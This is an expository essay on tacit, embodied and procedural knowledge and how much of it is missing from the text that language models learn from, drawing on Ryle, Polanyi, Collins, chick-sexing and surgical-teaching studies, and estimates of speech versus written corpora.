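# Tacit, embodied and procedural knowledge missing from text corpora

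## What is tacit knowledge, and why might a language model lack it?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group can use but has not put, or cannot put, into words. Kneading bread dough is an example. A good recipe gives the weights of flour, water, salt and yeast, and an instruction to knead for ten minutes or until the dough is smooth and elastic. It leaves out how hard to push, how to adjust as the dough tightens, what to do when the dough tears, and how much stickiness to accept before adding flour, which depends on the flour and the weather. It also doesn't convey what "elastic" feels like to someone who has never felt it. Most people who bake well learned these things by making bad loaves or by working beside a skilled baker.

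The Japanese company Matsushita, now Panasonic, ran into this problem in 1985, when it set out to build a home bread-making machine and had to mechanise the kneading. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel. After a period of imitation, she noticed that the baker was twisting the dough as well as stretching it. After a year of trial and error, the team built a prototype that reproduced this motion with ribs inside the dough case. The twist was easy to describe once someone had noticed it, but the pressure of the baker's hands is harder to put into words.

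Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, at first learned only from written text. A model may therefore lack a skill that the text doesn't capture, even if it was trained on a lot of writing about the subject.

### Knowing how and knowing that

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, gave philosophy its standard terms for the difference between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something, or know-how. Ryle asks his audience to imagine a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them, but he may still play badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot work out how to apply it.

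Someone who cannot apply maxims intelligently is not helped by a further maxim about when to use them, since he would have to apply that one intelligently too. Ryle argues more generally that if every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of considering a rule, nobody could ever begin. In his account, the rules mostly come after the skill. People reason well, and logicians later extract the pattern and teach it to novices. Chess manuals, on this view, are likewise a by-product of good chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* recounts the continuing dispute among philosophers over whether know-how is a kind of knowledge-that.

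The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that he could say he knew how to ride a bicycle but could not tell how he kept his balance. He explained that a cyclist relies on many small sensations to attend to the road ahead. He held that people are unsure, or entirely ignorant, of things they know only by relying on them in this way, and that focusing fully on one of them destroys its meaning. A few years later, in *The Tacit Dimension*, he summarized the idea as "we can know more than we can tell" and added the example of a familiar face, which a person can recognize among a million without being able to say how.

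Polanyi's slogan, "we can know more than we can tell", is ambiguous. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of later work in this tradition, asks whether he meant that people cannot tell everything they know at once, or that some of it can never be told. The difference matters a lot for a language model, because if people can tell each piece at some point, a large enough body of writing by many people over many years might contain most of the pieces.

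### Procedural memory and the patient H.M.

Psychologists draw a similar line within memory. In the standard model, as De Brigard (2019) describes it, people express declarative memory, which depends on consciousness, in reports, and procedural memory, which does not, in performance. The most famous evidence came from a patient known as H.M. In 1953 the neurosurgeon William Scoville removed structures from the inner part of both of H.M.'s temporal lobes to relieve severe epilepsy. H.M. had far fewer seizures afterward, but he could form almost no lasting memories of facts or events.

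In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that H.M. improved with practice at mirror drawing, in which he had to draw a line between the two outlines of a star while seeing his hand, the pencil and the star only in a mirror. He got faster and made fewer errors within each day and across three days of training, yet he remembered no details of the sessions and the task did not even feel familiar. In later experiments he started out worse than healthy volunteers on such tasks but kept improving, and he retained the mirror-drawing skill for nearly a year. In a maze-tracing task he got faster with practice but made as many errors as before, because he was learning the movements but not the route.

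*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (Stanley and Krakauer, 2013) argues that skill requires factual knowledge. H.M. had the facts he needed while he worked, because the experimenters gave him verbal instructions each time. Stanley and Krakauer think that selecting the right action is part of being skilled and takes knowledge of facts, which is a good reason not to treat tennis or surgery as purely physical. But they grant that such knowledge may not be needed for "motor acuity", the precision of an action that a person has already selected. H.M.'s motor acuity improved over three days of practice, and the instructions could not have given him that improvement.

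People also convey procedural knowledge through gestures. In the experiments reported in *Gestures make memories, but what kind?*, people watched a video of someone explaining how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs from peg to peg. Healthy participants who saw high, arching gestures, which a transcript of the explanation would have left out, later moved the discs in high arcs themselves. Patients with impaired procedural memory and intact declarative memory, roughly the reverse of H.M.'s condition, showed no such effect.

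### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks Polanyi's term covers several different kinds of knowledge. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he distinguishes relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words if they made the effort. It goes unsaid for ordinary reasons. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences" in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. His example is the TEA laser, a pulsed carbon dioxide laser that British laboratories were trying to copy in the 1970s. According to *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026), the design included a capacitor about the size of a car battery. A builder working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench, and the laser would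 fail. Builders who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. This shortened the connecting lead and so reduced its inductance, or opposition to rapid changes in current. Some of them did this without knowing that inductance mattered, and the explanation was published only later.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that if nobody knew the length of the lead was important, it is odd to call this knowledge. That may be right, but a laser built from the diagram alone still does not work.

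Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. The physics of balancing can be described, and Polanyi gave a formula for it. When a bicycle moving at speed v tips by an angle α, the rider must steer towards the side of the tilt, along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No human can ride by working this out, though Collins remarks that a robot with faster reactions might.

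Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community. Collins once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a competently written paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors, and asked whether they would follow it up. They said they would not, because they had never heard of the journal or the author and the paper struck them as a typical cranky attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that such judgements are almost entirely tacit and physicists learn them mainly by talking to one another in small, closed groups.

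A single skill usually draws on all three kinds of tacit knowledge. In kneading, the baker's twist was relational and the pressure of the hands is somatic. Collins writes that machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. He counts that judgement as collective.

### What a language model learns from

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. It uses a corpus, a very large body of text that includes web pages, books, scientific papers, news, forum discussions and computer code. Software cuts the text into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, to make the token that did come next a little more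 probable in that place. Training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The value of −log p is zero when p is one and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Developers repeat the process over trillions of tokens. After the words "knead until the dough is smooth and", a trained model will give "elastic" a high probability. It may learn more than the phrase, since anything it captures about how dough behaves will also help it predict what bakers write about their failures.

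Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, considers learning from the internet much closer to human learning than the older method, in which programmers interviewed experts and coded their answers. Those programs contained only the rules that an expert or a programmer could state. He still sees a gap between learning from the internet and growing up in a society, where a child absorbs speech and a moral sense from a family before going on to school and a trade.

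The original worry concerned models trained only on text, but today's leading systems also train on images and audio. They learn from demonstrations, which are records of a task that people have made or collected for training, and through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it according to scores on the results. Reinforcement learning weakens Collins and Thorne's claim that models seem to get cleverer because the human writing available to them improves or because people correct them by hand, since a model's own scored attempts add no human writing. Collins himself mentions programs that became unbeatable at chess in a day or two by playing millions of games against themselves. Unlike Ryle's bad player, these programs had a great deal of practice and no maxims.

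The point about closed groups is more convincing. Models can now handle speech, but experts don't record most of their conversations and wouldn't publish the recordings if they did.

### Four ways for know-how to be missing

Know-how can be absent from a corpus for four different reasons.

1. Nobody can state it. Balancing and recognising faces belong here. So does what Collins (2001) calls ostensive knowledge, which one experimenter can get across to another by pointing, demonstrating or letting them feel, and not by words, diagrams or photographs.

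2. Nobody bothered to state it, often because nobody noticed there was anything to state. In a difficult new experiment, Collins writes, two laboratories may focus on different variables, so that one does not know what to explain and the other does not know what to ask. Or an experimenter does something important out of habit, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them realising it. The baker's twist and the short laser lead are both of this sort.

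3. Somebody wrote it down, but the writing is private, or nobody has digitised it. Examples are a company's own instructions for closing its books each month, a potter's handwritten glaze notes, and a laboratory's emails.

4. People have described it, but the corpus holds no record of anyone doing it. Any number of pages explain kneading, and hardly any contain the path and force of a baker's hands. Chess is better off. Besides the maxims, a corpus can hold the moves of real games, which are a record of performance: data that people produce by doing a task, as against writing about it.

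The remedy depends on why the knowledge is missing. Getting private files takes permission or a scanner, and recording unnoticed habits takes an observer like Tanaka. Cameras, sensors and software that logs keystrokes can produce the missing records of performance. More prose won't teach a model a skill that nobody can state, but such records or the model's own practice might. Many skills are missing for more than one reason, and the reason can change over time. Inductance, for example, at first went unnoticed and later appeared in print. Collins and Thorne add that an active science keeps producing new unwritten know-how, so the written record is always somewhat behind.

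If much of what people can do never reached the corpus, a model's results on written tests will make the automation of other work look closer than it is. If models can infer most of the missing part from text, or acquire it by practice, the gap will limit them very little. If the missing part already sits in video archives and on company servers, it is what forecasters call an overhang, an unused resource that could raise AI ability abruptly once there is a method for using it. Such a rise would be contrary to the researcher Quintin Pope's argument that AI has already received the one-time gain from humanity's accumulated culture.

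## Can practical knowledge be put into words?

More writing can supply know-how that people have left unsaid, but not know-how that cannot be put into words. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about how much know-how is impossible to put into words, and some doubt that any is. Much of the argument goes back to Ryle, who tried to prove that no collection of facts, however complete, amounts to a skill.

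### Ryle's regress

Ryle's target was intellectualism, the view that knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one version of his argument, which combines this view with two further premises and derives an absurdity:

1. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
2. Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
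3. To use knowledge of a proposition, a person has to contemplate it, or bring it to mind.

Suppose a baker kneads some dough. She uses her knowledge of how to knead (premise 2), which is knowledge of a proposition (premise 1), perhaps that pushing with the heel of the hand stretches the dough. She has to contemplate this proposition (premise 3). But contemplating is also something she does, so she must first contemplate another proposition about how to contemplate, and so on without end. She could therefore never knead. Since bakers do knead, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the first.

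His critics reject premises 2 and 3 instead. The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson pointed out in 2001 that people digest food without knowing how to do it, so premise 2 is plausible only for things people do intentionally. Contemplating a proposition need not be intentional. A driver who brakes at a red light, for example, does not set out to contemplate the fact that the light is red. Carl Ginet challenged premise 3 by observing that people leaving a room turn the knob and push without thinking about it, although they know that this opens the door.

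Those replies defeat the argument as stated, but later philosophers have rebuilt it around intelligence instead of intention. Remembering to check the blind spot when reversing a car can be intelligent without being deliberate. So can recalling the right maxim at the right moment, which Ryle's bad chess player couldn't do. If every intelligent use of a fact draws on know-how, and know-how is only knowledge of more facts, the regress starts again. Intellectualists answer that an intelligent act may be evidence of knowledge that didn't guide it, much as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. They add that if using a fact always takes a further act, using know-how should too, and then Ryle's account also leads to a regress.

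So the regress supports the view that a person must at some point apply a rule without consulting another rule about how to apply it, but it does not refute intellectualism. Ryle's own slogan, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, was that knowing-how is logically prior to knowing-that.

### What the intellectualists concede

Stanley and Williamson also offered their own account of know-how. As *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* summarises it, Hannah knows how to cycle exactly when there is some method she knows would work for her and she holds this knowledge under a "practical mode of presentation".

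A mode of presentation is a way of grasping a fact. A man watching a security screen may see that somebody's shoelace is undone without realising he is looking at himself. Once he realises this, he bends down to tie it, although the fact about the shoelace is the same. A practical mode of presentation is supposed to be the way of grasping a method that lets a person carry it out.

The account needs this clause to handle cases like this one. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her and now knows that this is a way for him to swim, but he still can't swim. According to Stanley and Williamson, he knows the right fact but doesn't grasp it practically.

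Critics find the clause obscure, and John Koethe suspects that it reintroduces know-how under another name. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it can't solve the problem. Stanley later tried to do without it. He suggested that the beginner lacks knowledge of how he can swim in his present physical state, as opposed to how he could swim after training. One objection is the imagined case of Mary, a strong swimmer who forgets how to swim while her body stays the same. From a film of herself swimming the day before, she learns that this is how she can swim now, yet she too would drown.

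Carlotta Pavese has given the most definite account of what the clause means. She compares a practical grasp of a task to a computer program, which breaks the task down into operations that the system can already execute. On this account, a recipe works only if it breaks the task down into steps the cook can already do. For example, "fold the dough" is enough instruction for a baker but would puzzle someone who has never handled dough.

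This concedes a good deal to Ryle. Two people can accept the same sentences about swimming when only one of them can swim, and another sentence won't necessarily help the one who can't. Intellectualists may still say that the two differ in their knowledge of facts. But both sides agree that a learner needs more than words, and that how much the words help depends on what the learner can already do.

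### The bicycle rule

Polanyi wrote down a formula for balancing a bicycle, and Tsoukas (2002) explains in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* why it would hardly help a cyclist.

The formula comes from balancing two effects. When a bicycle leans, gravity pulls it further over, and steering towards the lean tends to push it back up. For a bicycle moving at speed v on a curve of radius R, the two effects cancel when tan θ = v²/(gR), where θ is the angle of lean and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For small angles in radians, this gives R ≈ v²/(gθ). A rider travelling at 5 metres per second who leans by two degrees therefore needs a curve with a radius of about 73 metres. At half the speed, the same lean needs a radius of about 18 metres, a turn four times as sharp.

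Even a rider who could do the calculation would fall off. The formula gives the curve on which the bicycle neither falls further nor rises. To get upright, she must turn more sharply than that and then straighten out, while the lean keeps changing and she has no instrument to measure it. Tsoukas adds that a rule guides action only after a person has absorbed it and stopped attending to it, and that this rule leaves out many other things that matter on the road. Polanyi thought that all teaching of skills leaves such a gap, which the pupil fills by discovering for himself what the teacher was unable to tell him.

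Cyclists also probably don't follow Polanyi's rule, even unconsciously. An ordinary bicycle partly balances itself, because its front wheel touches the road behind the line of the steering axis and tends to turn into a lean. One experimenter removed these self-steadying effects, blindfolded the riders and recorded their movements. After a short delay, the riders mostly turned the handlebars in proportion to how fast the bicycle was tipping, and they added brief pushes to control the lean. This rule is different from Polanyi's and easier to use, so a physicist's description of a skill doesn't necessarily describe anything in the person who has it.

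Collins uses the example to argue that Polanyi "made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is", in a passage quoted in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* (Kiesling, 2010). He suggests that a fast enough robot could ride by following the formula. If so, the obstacle lies in human nerves and muscles rather than in the limits of language.

Collins considers collective knowledge the hard case, and his example is riding a bicycle in traffic. A cyclist has to judge whether a driver has seen her, who will give way, and how much pushiness other people will tolerate. Riders learn these conventions by taking part, and the conventions differ between cities and change over time. The balancing formula works in both Amsterdam and Delhi, but nobody has a comparable formula for traffic, and one written this year might be wrong in ten years.

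### Too expensive to write down, or impossible?

Economists have instead asked when know-how is worth writing down. Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued in 2000 that most of what people call tacit knowledge could be codified but isn't, because writing it down would cost more than it returned.

A manual that costs C to produce and saves each of n readers an amount b is worth producing when nb is greater than C. A village bakery that takes on an apprentice every few years will teach by example, while a chain with four hundred branches will write a handbook, even though the bakers in both know the same things. On this view, less knowledge stays tacit as writing gets cheaper or the readership grows.

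Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that the barrier to putting practical knowledge into words is structural and that more funding would not remove it. Cheng uses the example of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on the blade's depth, which depends on the force he has just used, which depended on the angle of his wrist. Cheng says if-then rules cannot capture quantities that vary continuously and all depend on one another. Cheng cites as evidence the history of expert systems, the interview-based programs of the 1980s, which worked in narrow fields but failed as a general approach, while language models, which store what they learn in continuous parameters, succeeded.

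The argument from continuity doesn't work. Mathematicians often describe continuously coupled quantities in finite strings of symbols, as the one-line bicycle formula does for lean, speed and curvature. The historical argument also has a gap, because expert systems contained only the rules that people had found, and their failure is weak evidence about rules that nobody had found. A more limited claim survives these objections, which is that for some skills no description is both accurate and short enough for a person to learn from. A trained network's parameters, for example, are a finite list of numbers that anyone could print, but nobody would learn butchery by reading them.

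The cost argument also has a weakness, because it assumes the knowledge already exists in someone's head and only needs to be written down. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, Piore describes factories where the engineers who had designed a new machine ran it first and gradually handed it over to workers with less schooling. The workers came to understand the job differently from the engineers, had great trouble explaining how, and often altered the equipment to suit themselves. Piore is unsure whether such knowledge could be codified. He compares it to a language, which has a grammar and a dictionary, but native speakers don't learn from them and usage soon outgrows them. If the comparison holds, the knowledge could be written down at any given moment, but the record would have to be continually revised.

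### Sexing chicks

These positions predict different outcomes when someone seriously tries to write down a supposedly inexpressible skill, as psychologists did for the sexing of day-old chicks.

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before spending money on feed, but visible differences, such as the comb, appear only after a month. In the late 1920s, Japanese researchers found that a tiny bump inside the chick's vent, which sexers call the bead, distinguishes the sexes. Professionals learned to sort about a thousand chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for around half a second. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that sexers claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

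The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to work out from a published set of pictures how male and female chicks differ. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes how he and Shiffrar found the answer with help from Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks over fifty years. They asked Carlson to circle the important region in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they could see that the male's genital bead bulges outward and the female's is flat or hollow. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the contrast, he agreed with it.

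They then tested 36 students and faculty members on 18 pictures, half male and half female. Some of these novices got a single sheet that took about a minute to read. It explained where to find the bead and what to look for, with a few example drawings. Male beads, according to the sheet, look "round and fullish like a ball or watermelon".

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
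| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% (tested once) | |

The novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the novices' scores and the professionals' rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which suggests that the sheet contained much of the information the professionals used.

The result challenges the view that such skills can't be put into words. Polanyi, for example, thought that doctors and insect taxonomists learn to recognise their specimens only by practice under a teacher. The result also challenges the cost argument, because the sheet was cheap and the skill was valuable. Hatcheries had been paying for the skill for half a century, and schools had been teaching it since 1934, yet none of the five professionals remembered seeing a diagram like this in training. They had learned by sexing live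 birds while an expert checked the results. The expensive part was finding out what to write, and nobody could have known in advance how much that would cost.

The novices still could not do a chick sexer's job. The test used pictures of rare and difficult types. The professionals had never worked from pictures, and they could not squeeze the bead to see how its shape changed. The instruction sheet also did not teach the novices to hold a chick and open its vent without harming it. Biederman and Shiffrar calculated that the instructed novices would have scored 89.8% on pictures of an ordinary mix of birds. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers one cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each error, so a sexer needed about 97% accuracy to break even. At 89.8%, a novice would have owed the hatchery nearly three cents a bird. The professionals said they had reached 95% in two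 or three months and then spent years learning the rare types. A minute of reading replaced a surprising amount of practice, but not the practice a sexer needed to make money.

### Improvement without understanding

In the chick experiment, somebody eventually found the explanation. A 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues shows how far people can get without one. Students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding four weights along its spokes. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where its centre of mass lies at the start. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two arrangements and their scores to the next student in a chain of five.

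Across 14 such chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. The experimenters also showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would win. The average score was 4.60 at the start of the chains and 4.47 at the end, so the students' understanding of the wheels had not improved.

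In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory and pass it on. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong, and they narrowed what the next student tried. Students who inherited a theory about the distance of the weights from the axle understood that factor better than students without a theory, but they understood the centre of mass less well.

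The task was small, and with only two factors the gain on one made up for the loss on the other, which may not hold for a bow or a kayak. The know-how was also partly explicit, since four numbers describe a wheel completely. The students managed without knowing why the numbers worked. Piore cites a similar case on an industrial scale, the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where productivity grew by about 2% a year for 15 years with no new capital investment. If technology often advances in this way, some explanations are missing from the written record because nobody ever had them.

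### Learning from examples

Although a learner may not need the rules stated, traditional programmers had to write out every step of a task to automate it, so they could automate only what someone could fully describe. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox" and used it to explain why computers had taken over much routine clerical and production work, which follows explicit procedures. They had made much less progress with tasks such as cleaning a hotel room or persuading a client, which people do without being able to state the rules. Piore reads Autor as concluding that machines would never fully substitute for the human capacity to generate and maintain tacit knowledge, and he calls that conclusion premature.

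Machine learning gets round the paradox by changing what the programmer has to supply. For chick sexing, she would collect photographs of chicks, each labelled with its known sex, instead of writing a rule about convex beads. A training program would then adjust the network's parameters until its answers matched the labels. Nobody has to know which features the network uses. In 2016 the program AlphaGo, which had learned from records of earlier games and from playing against itself, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Expert Go players can't fully explain how they judge a position, and DeepMind's engineers did not need them to. A program also doesn't have to reach its answers the way a person does, as long as the answers are good. But the method does need examples or a way to practise, and photographs of chicks would not be enough to teach a machine how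 to hold one.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models themselves acquire tacit knowledge. She uses the term in a technical sense that the philosopher Martin Davies introduced in 1990. In this sense, tacit knowledge of a rule requires more than behaviour that happens to fit the rule, but the rule need not be written explicitly into the system. Davies set three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings. Inputs that belong together in meaning must produce their outputs through a common internal cause. Those inputs must also share some internal feature that activates that cause.

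A network would pass the test if a single internal structure produced all its answers about the Eiffel Tower, but not if it had memorised a separate answer to every question. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by altering the structure and seeing which answers change. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the parameters of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model's answers changed for paraphrases of the edited sentence as well as for the sentence itself, and mostly stayed the same on unrelated subjects.

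Davies thought that neural networks would fail his third condition, because a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the representations need only be close together, not identical. The amendment is reasonable, but it loosens the definition so that the models qualify. She calls the evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over to paraphrases or changed other facts. Later researchers also found that editing other parts of the model worked about as well, which makes it less clear where the model stores a fact.

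Polanyi used "tacit knowledge" for what people can do but cannot put into words, whereas Davies's conditions concern how a system stores whatever guides its behaviour. A model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is counts as tacit in Davies's sense, even though guidebooks give the location and the model can state it on request. A baker's knowledge of how hard to press dough is tacit in Polanyi's sense, and the experiment on GPT-J provides no evidence about whether a model could acquire it.

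Grammar is tacit in both senses. Native speakers follow rules that most of them could not state, and according to Budding, there is fairly robust evidence that language models learn such rules. The models did not need the grammar books in their training data to do so, because every ordinary sentence is a product of the skill. A page about kneading is also a product of skill, but of skill at writing rather than at kneading.

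## How much practical knowledge is missing from written text?

Knowledge management consultants, who help companies keep and share what their staff know, often say that 80 or 90% of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, but nobody seems to have measured it. QI Macros' *Knowledge Management*, a software vendor's page, quotes a magazine article about the wisdom in employees' heads, "the 80 percent of every company's know-how that walks out the door" each evening. The article treats the number as common knowledge. A columnist in KMWorld's *The third place of knowledge management* repeats a figure of 95%, admits to having "no idea" how anyone calculated it, but trusts it because it matches what consultants see. The closest thing to data is a consultant's remark that most people, when asked, put the tacit share of their organisation's vital knowledge above 70%, which is at best a survey of impressions.

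For years, sellers of document systems cited a rival statistic, that 90% of corporate memory exists on paper, and credited it to a 1998 study by the accountants Coopers & Lybrand. Mancini (2010), in *Have I Perpetuated an ECM Urban Legend?*, admitted that he had often used the figure in talks and now suspected it was a myth. If it were true, at most 10% of a company's memory could exist only in people's heads, so the two industries' statistics can't both be right.

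Calculating a percentage also requires a way to count knowledge, which has no natural unit. To count what a baker knows, someone would first have to decide how many items "how to knead" amounts to. Researchers who have produced actual figures avoided this problem by counting the steps in a single procedure.

### What surgeons leave out

In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), Maura Sullivan, Richard Clark and colleagues counted the steps that surgeons omit when they teach a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They filmed three surgeons teaching it at the University of Southern California and transcribed their words. To get a full description of the operation, they interviewed three other surgeons using cognitive task analysis, in which the interviewer presses an expert for the cues, choices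 and reasons behind each step. They compared the transcripts with the list of 46 steps that came from these interviews.

| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average number left out while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

People who write about training often say that experts omit 70% of what they know. That figure fits the knowledge and decision steps here but not the actions, and the three rows combined give about 60%. The sample is also so small, with three surgeons and five decisions, that one more remark from one surgeon would have lowered the 73% to 67%.

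The surgeons did worst at explaining how to carry out an action, which they did for only 13% of the 27 actions. They may have shown with their hands what they didn't say, since the researchers compared only transcripts with the list. But a model that learns from text would have only the transcripts, not the film, so it would miss anything the surgeons showed without describing.

The three teachers then went through the interview themselves. They described 44% of the steps before the interviewer prompted them and 66% afterwards. Surgery does not seem unusual, since Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) note in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* that research in various fields has found that experts leave out critical information about their judgements and decisions.

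The list contains only steps that at least one surgeon described. The 60% therefore measures what experts leave out, and it can't include anything that no surgeon is able to put into words.

The figure also describes individual surgeons, whereas a corpus contains the writing of many. If each surgeon independently leaves out a given step with probability 0.6, the chance that n surgeons all leave it out is 0.6ⁿ, or 22% for three surgeons and 0.6% for ten. But if practice makes the same steps automatic for everybody, they will all omit the same ones, and more accounts won't help. The actual overlap is presumably somewhere between these two cases. Textbook authors also revise their work and show it to colleagues, which someone talking through an operation doesn't do. A library may therefore be much more complete than any one author's account, and in some comparisons language models have given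 fuller accounts of a task than the experts who do it.

### What typists can't report

Typing allows a cleaner test because the facts are few and undisputed. Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard*, asked skilled typists where the letters are. In one experiment, according to Newsday's *Skilled typing may rely on more than knowing the keys*, 100 people who typed an average of 72 words a minute had 80 seconds to fill in a blank keyboard. They placed about 15 of the 26 letters correctly. When the experimenters asked about one key at a time, the typists got 79% right instead of 57%, though they still did better when typing.

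To test whether typists memorise the layout as beginners and then forget it, the researchers taught 24 skilled typists to use a Dvorak keyboard, which has the letters in different places. Vanderbilt University (2013) reports that once they had become reasonably proficient, they could place only 17 letters on a blank Dvorak keyboard, about as many as typists could on the familiar one, although they had had little time to forget the new layout. Gordon Logan, one of the researchers, concluded that "we can't know it because we don't consciously learn how to do it". That goes too far, since someone who can place 17 of 26 letters knows a good deal about the layout.

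Typists can also recover the missing facts by typing. In *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), Liu, Crump and Logan asked typists to judge the direction from one letter to another. Typists who had to imagine the keyboard were slower and less accurate than either those who could look at it or those who typed the two letters first.

Typists can't fully describe the QWERTY layout, but thousands of documents, including manuals and encyclopedias, describe it completely, and a language model can recite it. Text mostly lacks the typists' movements, such as which finger travels when and how the hand gets ready for the next letter while it strikes this one. Asking people what they can state is therefore an unreliable way to find out what is missing from writing. Even a baker who talks fluently about dough may never have mentioned twisting it.

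### A few days of talk

Another approach is to compare how much people say with how much they write, without looking at particular skills. The psychologist Matthias Mehl told Rajalakshmi (2026), in *Are we talking less?*, that people speak about 12,700 words a day on average. He and Valeria Pfeifer got this figure by pooling 22 studies in which about 2,200 people wore a recorder in daily life. The device automatically recorded short intervals, often 30 seconds in every 12 minutes.

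Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there, in the limit?* (2024) takes a world population of 8.1 billion and assumes that 90% of people are old enough to speak. It uses an older estimate of 16,000 words a day, but with Mehl's newer one the sum is:

8.1 billion × 0.9 × 12,700 ≈ 92.6 trillion words a day

92.6 trillion ÷ 0.75 words per token ≈ 123 trillion tokens a day

The usual estimate of the text available for training comes from the research group Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which puts the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. People worldwide speak that many tokens in about two and a half days, or between about one and eight days across the interval. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, which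 people speak in about three hours.

| Body of text | Trillions of tokens | Equivalent in world speech |
|---|---|---|
| Every distinct book | 21 | 4 hours |
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 1 day |
| Effective stock of public text | 300 | 2.4 days |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 | 4 days |
| Stored private email and messages | 1,850 | 15 days |
| Whole web, including pages behind logins | 3,100 | 25 days |

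The figures for books and private messages come from Educating Silicon, and the rest from Epoch AI.

The 300 trillion figure counts text more than once, because a model can usefully train on the same text several times. In the full paper, first released in 2022 and since revised, Villalobos and colleagues start from the indexed web and judge that 10 to 40% of its text is worth training on after duplicates are removed. Without the adjustment for repeated training, the usable part of the indexed web would come to roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens.

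The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as good text. In 2022 the same researchers estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens. By 2024 other groups had found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections of books and papers, and that repeating data did little harm. The estimate rose about thirtyfold, mostly because of these findings rather than new writing.

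The speech figure is also rough. Most participants lived in the United States, with a few in Europe and elsewhere, and nobody has comparable recordings for most of the world. Mehl also found that the daily average was falling by 338 words a year. At that rate, it would have fallen from about 16,000 in 2005 to roughly 11,300 by 2019, when the data end, so 12,700 is better read as an average over the whole period than as the latest value. Even if the true figure were half as large, five days of talk would match the effective stock.

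The comparison is much weaker evidence about knowledge than it seems, because most talk repeats other talk, and so does a lot of writing. Removing every duplicate from FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens already filtered from Common Crawl, would shrink it by about three quarters. The quantity that pretraining lowers, −log p, measures this more exactly. A token to which a model gives probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information beyond what the model could predict. A token with a probability of 50% carries one bit, and a token with a probability of 99% carries about 0.014 bits. A recording of a billion people saying good morning would therefore add billions of tokens but very little information.

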